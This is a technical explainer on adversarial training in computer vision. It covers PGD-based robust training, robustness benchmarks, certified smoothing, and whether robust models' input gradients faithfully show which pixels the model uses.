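# Adversarial Training in Computer Vision: Human-Aligned Gradients, Lost Accuracy and Use in Safety-Critical Systems

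## What are adversarial training and input gradients?

Adversarial training trains image classifiers so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change the model's answer. An attacker can often make a highly accurate neural network misclassify a photograph by shifting thousands of pixel values by amounts too small for the eye to notice. Adversarial training creates such altered images during training and fits the model to them. It has held up better than most other defences, many of which failed against stronger attacks, and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a leading defence.

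Adversarial training has two side effects. The derivatives of a robust model's output with respect to the pixels tend to look like edges and object shapes, and the model usually classifies ordinary images less accurately than it would with standard training. Both effects matter where people most want robustness, such as in self-driving cars, because engineers would like to check what a perception model responds to and cannot lightly accept more mistakes in ordinary conditions.

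### Classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable weights, written θ. It takes an array of pixel values x and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Research in this field often uses the datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

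Training uses a measure of error called the loss, L(θ, x, y), where y is the true label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images. A model trained this way on only unaltered images is called a standard model.

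The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of a chosen class's score, with respect to the pixel values instead of the weights, which are held fixed. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss or score would change if that value rose a little.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) turned this list of numbers into a picture called a saliency map. They started from a linear model, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x + b. The gradient of that score is the weight vector w, and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at that image. The map shows the absolute value of each gradient entry or, for colour images, the largest absolute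 value among the three channels at each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

A bright spot on such a map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, but that pixel may not have contributed much to the decision. In a linear model, for example, a black pixel with a large weight shows up bright even though its value of zero adds nothing to the score. A map can also look sensible to people without showing what the model uses, and what the model uses may not be the right evidence for the task.

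### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Claims that a model resists such inputs mean little without a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. It usually consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, which caps that size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) also assumes that the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, which is called the white-box setting.

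The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget allows a few large changes or many small ones.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by at most eight of the original levels, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Under 4/255 it stays between 96 and 104. For ℓ2, a length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

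A robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and budget, because budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that is common on the same dataset.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. Standard training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over the data. They put an attacker inside the average:

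min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most for a given image and set of weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. If the loss is small for every allowed δ, no attack within the budget can succeed.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training depends on a good approximation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the one that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the input gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Using only the gradient's sign makes sense under an ℓ∞ budget because the budget limits each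 pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

Mądry and colleagues searched more carefully with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps instead of one large one. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Add to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and +ε, so that the search starts somewhere inside the allowed region.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
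3. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. Values must also stay within the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the model's weights on the final image, with the original label.

On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. A pixel with an original value of 100 might randomly start at 97. If its gradient stays positive, the first five steps raise it to 107. The sixth and seventh steps would each push it past the limit of 108, so the projection returns it to 108 both times.

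Step 5 needs justification because the attacked image depends on the weights that the update is about to change. Mądry and colleagues cited Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, which shows that the gradient at the worst-case point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions fail for real networks, which are not smooth everywhere and for which PGD finds only approximate maxima. The justification therefore rests partly on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

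Training on random noise protects a network from attack much less than adversarial training with changes of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.25. A standard network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Training with random shifts of ±ε at each pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise helps little because its changes mostly cancel one another out instead of all pushing the same way, as an attacker's do.

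The search takes a lot of computation, because seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update. Training against a single-step attack takes much less, but it can lead to a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues describe how accuracy under PGD can collapse to nearly 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), even as accuracy under the single-step attack rises above accuracy on unaltered images. Testing such a model only with the attack used in training would therefore make it seem highly robust.

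### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

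Weak attacks therefore make weak defences look robust, and for some years many papers reported robustness that later proved false. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size, which suits only some models, and to its use of cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the probability of the right class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

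Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from differences between class scores, which does not fade when the model is very confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

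Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the score-difference attack. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell only modestly, to 44.04%.

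RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. Its ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for both CIFAR sets. Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because such designs often defeat standard attacks without adding real robustness. When AutoAttack flags its own result as possibly unreliable, the maintainers invite attacks designed for that model.

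In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models across four of the leaderboard's tracks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ reached 75.28% robust accuracy, up from 44%, and 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best standard model. An attacker with a budget of eight brightness levels can still defeat it on about a quarter of the test images. The ranking covers only the stated budgets. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and a high rank is not evidence that a model can withstand a sticker on a road sign or a rotated camera.

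Guaranteeing robustness requires a proof rather than an attack, and randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get one for large networks. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top class comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The two probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than with certainty. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with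 a model that had 67% clean accuracy, and 12% at radius 3.0 with a model that had 44%.

### A linear example

We can use a linear classifier to show why training against an attacker changes the gradient. Let the score be w·x, where a positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1. For an image of class +1, the score is also the margin, which measures how far the score is on the correct side of zero. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by the same amount, which reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each change is tiny, but the total drop in the margin grows with the number of features, and images have thousands.

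Suppose one strong feature has value 1 and weight 1, and 100 weak features each have value 0.1 and weight 0.1. The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.2.

| Features | Clean margin | Loss to the attacker | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 weak features | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | −1 |
| All together | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

The classifier has a larger margin on clean inputs when it uses all its features, but the attacker flips its answer. When it uses only the strong feature, the attack reduces its margin from 1 to 0.8 and its answer stays correct. In general, a feature with value v and positive weight w contributes w(v − ε) in the worst case, so it helps only if v exceeds ε. At this budget every weak feature lowers the worst-case margin, so training that minimises the worst-case loss will push the weights of the weak features towards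 zero.

The gradient of the score is w. It has 101 non-zero entries for the first classifier, one large and a hundred small, but only one for the robust classifier, because that model stopped using the weak features.

Standard training keeps the weak features because together they can predict the label more accurately than the strong one, which an example with only one image can't show. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a version in which the strong feature agrees with the label only, for example, 95% of the time, while the weak features combined predict it more than 99% of the time. They also trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found the same pattern in real data. The standard classifier gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to features whose correlation fell below a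 certain threshold.

Deep networks are not linear, and their gradients differ from image to image, so the example only suggests what might happen in them. The strong feature in the example survives because it is large compared with ε, and such a feature could belong to either the object or the background.

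## How do robust models' gradients differ, and do they show what the model uses?

In the linear example, training against an attacker removed a hundred small entries from the gradient and left one large one. Tsipras and colleagues also trained standard and robust deep convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges many of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. They then plotted the gradient of the loss for individual test images, only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest.

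The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. Earlier researchers had needed extra processing to get readable pictures from standard networks. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory and judged the pictures by eye, and much of the later work also relied on visual inspection.

### Following the gradient

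A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to an image, but Tsipras and colleagues also tested large ones. They ran PGD on test images to raise the loss, with a far larger budget than in training. On Restricted ImageNet, for example, they trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and then allowed changes of up to 40. The images made with a standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those made with a robust network took on features of another class and could often be mistaken for members of it.

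This result is also some evidence that the robustness is real. Some defences appear to work only because their gradients give an attacker no useful direction. That is less likely here, because following the gradient leads to a recognisable image of another class.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images with a robust classifier instead of a network trained for that task. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images and drew a random starting image from it. They then used PGD to lower the loss for that class, keeping the image within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the start. With small changes to the objective, the same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs, turned sketches into realistic images of animals and changed apples into oranges.

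The pictures did well on one common measure of quality and badly on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently, was 259.0 on ImageNet, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, was 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the difference to their pictures being in effect adversarial examples. These often fool other models too, so the classifier behind the Inception Score probably labels them with too much confidence. The team's own ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a model can produce convincing pictures of a class and still misclassify most photographs.

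They also report that when they trained ℓ∞-robust classifiers only to tell horses from zebras, following the gradient did not turn one animal into the other. They attribute this to the classifiers relying on backgrounds rather than the animals, despite robust training.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier's gradients to guide a diffusion model, a dedicated image generator that works by removing noise step by step. The paper reported better images than with a standard classifier.

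### Inside the network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at the layer just before the class scores. A network's activations in this layer form a list of numbers called the representation, R(x), and the final layer is a linear classifier on that list. They took two unrelated images, x₁ and x₂, and searched for the change δ to x₁ that would bring its representation closest to that of x₂:

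min over δ of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

With a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the result still looked almost the same as x₁, even though its representation nearly matched that of x₂. With a robust ResNet-50, the result looked like x₂. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from x₁, the robust network's representations of the result and x₂ stayed far apart until the limit was much larger than the one used in training. The robust network even gave recognisable reconstructions of images from classes absent from its training data.

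They also changed images to increase the value of a single component of the representation. In the robust network, the same component produced the same recognisable feature, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images. In the standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless.

### Is adversarial training necessary?

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image, produces robust classifiers without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the image-making experiments on a smoothed ImageNet classifier. Cohen and colleagues had trained its underlying network in earlier work, using images with random noise and no adversarial examples. After 300 gradient steps towards a target class, the pictures resembled that class, as they did for an adversarially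 trained network.

With noise of standard deviation 1.0, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while at 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Even the better pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

Averaging might explain why the pictures look clean. Kaur and colleagues estimated each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies of the image, which is the same calculation as SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up saliency maps. When they used only one noisy copy per step, the pictures looked only slightly less developed. This makes averaging a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the noise also partly averages out over 300 steps. They also chose their loss function because its results looked better than those from cross-entropy, so the experiment shows that the effect is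 possible under smoothing rather than how strong it usually is.

The effect does not require much robustness either. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
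|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained models visibly followed the image. The model trained at 1/255 lost no clean accuracy, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could fool it almost every time. A readable gradient is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust at the budget a user needs. The standard model's 90.88% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, where the best standard models exceed 99%, so a better-trained model might lose more accuracy at small budgets.

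Aggarwal and colleagues also measured whether the models' heat maps could locate birds in photographs. They drew a box from each map and counted it as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. A standard ResNet-50 succeeded on 60.4% of the images. The smallest training budget raised this to 77.9%, but the largest reached only 69.9%, so more robustness did not keep improving the maps. Classification accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.7% at the smallest budget and 70.0% at the largest. *MAGIC* (2022), a later image-synthesis method, uses a classifier trained with a small budget because such a classifier keeps high accuracy.

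The box test is better than judging pictures by eye, but it only measures whether a map covers the bird. Although people would want the model to use the bird, it may have used something else.

### One name for several effects

Researchers use the phrase "perceptually aligned gradients" for several of these results. Kaur and colleagues define it to mean that following the gradient of a class score for many steps produces an image that resembles the class. Aggarwal and colleagues also apply it to the gradient of a single unaltered image, drawn as a map. The closely related experiments on representations concern the features available to the final layer rather than the score of any class.

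These results show different things about a model. A gradient map describes the model's response to tiny changes in one photograph, so it is the natural choice for explaining a decision about that photograph. Changing the photograph along the gradient for hundreds of steps shows what would make the model more confident in a class. If this produces a zebra in an empty field, we learn that the model responds to stripes, but not which pixels of the original photograph led it to predict "horse". Visualising a component of the model's representation may show a clear feature that has little influence on that prediction.

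The gradient map is the relevant result for an engineer checking why a perception model reported a pedestrian. Impressive synthetic images are only indirect support for trusting that map.

### Why looking at a map is not enough

A map is faithful to a model if it marks the parts of the image that the model's prediction depends on. People can't judge this by looking at the map, because they don't already know what the model uses. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging maps by eye can be badly misleading.

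"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the saliency map at each stage. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

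Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser map built from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It produces sharp, attractive pictures by discarding negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, but its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

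Other popular methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the maps from these methods changed numerically but still showed the outline of a bird, because the outline came from the photograph.

Later researchers have repeated and extended the tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every one that leaves the backward pass unmodified produces different maps when the model's weights are randomised. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to models that locate and name objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used weight randomisation to check its own maps.

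The clear gradients of robust models do not have the same fault as Guided Backpropagation. Researchers use the same formula to compute gradients for standard and robust networks, so the difference between noise and outlines must come from the weights. But a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. If it traced every edge in a street scene, even those that had no effect on the decision, it would look clear but explain very little about the decision. The sanity checks can therefore rule out a method, but they cannot establish that its maps are faithful.

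### Testing whether large gradients mark important pixels

People usually read a gradient map by assuming that pixels with larger gradients, ignoring sign, matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) stated this assumption in a form that experiments can test.

One way to test whether a model uses the pixels with the largest gradients is to delete them and measure how far accuracy falls. But this leaves images full of holes, unlike anything the model saw in training, so accuracy might fall just because the images are strange. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this problem by training a new model on the masked images, a method called remove and retrain (ROAR). Shah and colleagues extended it into a test called DiffROAR, which compares the pixels with the largest gradients to those with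 the smallest.

1. Train a standard or robust model on the original dataset.
2. For every training and test image, compute the gradient of the predicted class's score and rank the pixel values by the absolute size of their gradient.
3. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of values in each image and sets the rest to zero. Make another that keeps only the bottom k%.
4. Train a new model with the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
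5. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom k% from the accuracy for the top k%.

If a new model reaches 70% accuracy with the top tenth of the values and 50% with the bottom tenth, the DiffROAR score at k = 10% is +20 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the values with the smallest gradients were more useful for predicting the label than those with the largest.

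Shah and colleagues ran the test on four datasets, with k from 5% to 100% and five runs per setting. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes. They trained the robust models with PGD under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Network | Standard models | Robust models |
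|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher than standard at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | No better than random for most k | Positive for all k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

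The negative scores are the most surprising result. They mean that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a standard network's gradient map was worse than random selection at finding the informative pixels. The robust networks' maps did separate more informative pixels from less informative ones, and larger training budgets widened the separation on all four datasets.

The pattern also held in other convolutional networks. At k = 20%, standard training gave scores of roughly −5 points for DenseNet-121, +2 for Inception v3 and +1 for VGG-11. After ℓ∞ adversarial training at 6/255, their scores were roughly +15. Shah and colleagues found similar results when they used the gradient of the loss rather than of the class score, and when they replaced the removed CIFAR-10 pixels with noise instead of zeros.

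Retraining solves the problem of strange images, but the score then depends on models other than the one being examined. DiffROAR measures how much a new model can learn about the label from the pixels that remain. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidence about the original model only if both models learn the same features, and they cite evidence that networks with the same architecture usually learn similar ones.

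The assumption could fail. Suppose a classifier recognises cows entirely by the grass around them, but its gradient map highlights the cows. A new model trained on the highlighted pixels might do very well by learning the shape of cows, and the map would then get a high score even though it misrepresented the original classifier. A map that correctly highlighted the grass could also score well, since grass predicts cows in such a dataset. A high score therefore can't show that the original model uses the right evidence.

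The positions of the remaining pixels may also reveal the label. A robust model's highest-ranked pixels can trace an object's outline, and a new model could learn the outline even if the values inside it carried little information. Using noise instead of zeros makes the outline harder to see but does not necessarily remove it. The large gap between standard and robust models is still good evidence that their gradients differ in more than appearance, but it is less certain how much of the gap reflects faithfulness.

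### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a model uses. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative part of every image is known. Each image consists of two square blocks stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes.

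Standard and robust models both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, which confirms that they relied on the digit. The standard models' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the robust models' gradients highlighted the digit and left the null block nearly blank. The robust models' gradients were therefore more faithful here, and this evidence does not depend on retraining.

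Shah and colleagues suggest that the standard models' gradients suffer from feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images. For example, the map for an image with its digit at the bottom would also highlight the top, because other images have their digit there. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The standard models' gradients then highlighted only the digit block, as the hypothesis predicts.

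Five other methods of explaining a standard model's predictions also highlighted the null block on the original dataset, so the leakage does not come only from the use of gradients. One of these methods, occlusion, covers patches of the image and records how the output changes. Nearly all of the methods stopped highlighting the block when applied to robust models. The exception was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a prediction's score among the pixels. It still highlighted the block on the robust ResNet-18.

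A leaked gradient correctly measures a standard model's sensitivity to the null block, since drawing part of a digit there might really change the model's score. The mistake is to read the gradient map as a list of the pixels that produced the prediction. A reader could make the same mistake with the black pixel in the linear model.

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can arise in a simplified version of the data. In its smallest form, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and its position varies between inputs. The other nine numbers are zero. They considered a network with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width, where earlier theory shows that training, if it converges, reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin. They proved that one such classifier has a gradient with the same non-zero size at each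 of the first five positions and zero at the other five. The gradient therefore doesn't show which of the five positions holds the signal in a given input.

In the ten-number case, the classifier in the proof effectively adds up the first five numbers and uses the sign of the total as its answer. If the third number is +1, the total is 1, and raising any of the five would raise the total equally. The classifier is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can flip its answer by lowering all five, which brings the total to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75.

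A classifier could resist this attack by ignoring any number within 0.35 of zero. The empty positions would then contribute nothing, and the third number would fall only to 0.65, which is still large enough to count. This would also remove the leakage, because small changes at the empty positions would have no effect and the gradient there would be zero.

Shah and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number data. The standard network's gradient was spread equally over the five possible positions, while the gradient of the network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 was concentrated on the position that held the signal. Both networks classified every test input correctly. Their proof, however, does not cover adversarial training. They conjecture that each hidden unit in the robust classifier responds to only one position, and only above a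 threshold, and they show that such a classifier would have a gradient free of leakage. It remains unproved that adversarial training produces this classifier. The link between this small example and the broader idea that robust gradients stay close to the data manifold (the set of natural-looking images) is even weaker.

BlockMNIST also differs from many real photographs in that its null block never helps to predict the class. Backgrounds in photographs often do help, as the horse and zebra classifiers showed, and a faithful map of a model that relies on the background would highlight it.

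## Why does robust training align gradients with what people see?

Adversarial training gives a model no information about which pixels people find important, and its attacks may change an image in any direction within the budget, so it is surprising that the resulting gradients follow edges and shapes. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes an explanation based on the data manifold, the tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays that natural images fill. If robust training makes a model respond weakly to changes that lead off the manifold, its gradient will consist mainly of changes that keep an image looking natural.

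### Directions on and off the manifold

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If natural images lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, that surface is nearly flat close to any image x. The tangent space at x is the flat space that best approximates the surface there. Moving along it might turn an object slightly or deepen a shadow, while moving at right angles to it gives an array that no longer looks natural, such as the same photograph with faint static.

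Any small change u splits into an on-manifold part, which lies in the tangent space, and an off-manifold part u_off at right angles to it. The gradient g of a model's output f splits the same way, into g_on and g_off. Because these are at right angles, ‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖².

Srinivas and colleagues define two properties with these parts. A model has relative off-manifold robustness if the off-manifold part of random noise accounts for only a small share of the model's response:

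E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

It has on-manifold gradient alignment if only a small share of the gradient's squared length lies off the manifold:

‖g − g_on‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ₂

They proved that the two ratios become equal for Gaussian noise as the noise shrinks to zero. The proof needs only the first-order expansion f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ g·u, where u is a small change and g is the gradient. If the components of u are independent with variance σ², the cross terms average to zero and the expected square of g·u is σ²‖g‖². Off-manifold noise has no effect through g_on, so its expected squared effect is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing this by σ²‖g‖² leaves ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², the share of the gradient that lies off the manifold.

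Suppose the data lie in two dimensions and the manifold runs along the first axis. A model with gradient (3, 1) has an off-manifold share of 1/(9 + 1) = 0.10. If training shrinks the second component to 0.3, the share falls to 0.09/9.09, or about 0.01. The first component is still 3, so the model's response to natural variation is unchanged.

This equality holds for any smooth function, trained or not. It does not explain why robust models have a small off-manifold share, or why people find such gradients readable. It also holds only for very small noise. A longer step off a curved manifold may land on another part of it. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for this to matter little, but they do not prove it.

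### Signal, distractor and the best possible classifier

A gradient could lie on the data manifold and still highlight the background, because backgrounds also vary naturally. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal and a distractor. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the rest statistically independent of the label. The signal manifold contains only the natural variation in those pixels.

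They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows exactly how likely each image is within each class and so makes the fewest errors possible. Its gradient, for equally common classes, is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

Suppose this classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat and 10% of showing a dog. Brightening a background pixel raises the log density of the image at a rate of 0.7 under both classes, so the gradient there is 0.7 − (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0. Brightening a pixel on the animal's ear raises the log density at a rate of 2 for cats and lowers it at a rate of 1 for dogs, so the gradient there is 2 − (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.3. The best classifier's gradient therefore highlights the ear but not the background.

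Srinivas and colleagues present a theorem that the input gradients of Bayes-optimal classifiers lie on the signal manifold. They work with slightly noisy data, as diffusion models do, because exact image densities are zero or undefined away from the data manifold.

The proof assumes that the background term is the same for every class, as in the example, but the background's independence from the label does not guarantee this. Suppose a background pixel has value L, the lighting level, while an object pixel has a value near L + 1 for one class and near L − 1 for the other. The background pixel alone is independent of the class, so it counts as distractor. But the best classifier subtracts it from the object pixel, so its gradient is equally large at both pixels. The theorem holds if signal and distractor are also independent within each class, but lighting, shadows and reflections often make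 an object's pixels correlate with those of its surroundings.

Extending the argument from the best classifier to trained networks relies on a hypothesis. Srinivas and colleagues propose that people recognise gradients as meaningful exactly when the gradients lie on the signal manifold, and that robust models have such gradients.

### Why a uniform penalty acts unevenly

Common methods of robust training treat all directions alike and have no information about the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues explain the uneven result with gradient-norm regularisation, a simpler method that adds a penalty λ‖g‖² to the loss. The penalty splits into λ‖g_on‖² and λ‖g_off‖². To tell the classes apart, a model must change its output along the manifold, so shrinking g_on eventually raises the ordinary loss. The training images all lie on the manifold, so training can shrink g_off without raising the ordinary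 loss.

A linear model with output ax₁ + bx₂ makes this concrete. Let the training data be the point (1, 0) with label 1 and the point (−1, 0) with label −1. The squared error plus the penalty is

(1 − a)² + λ(a² + b²)

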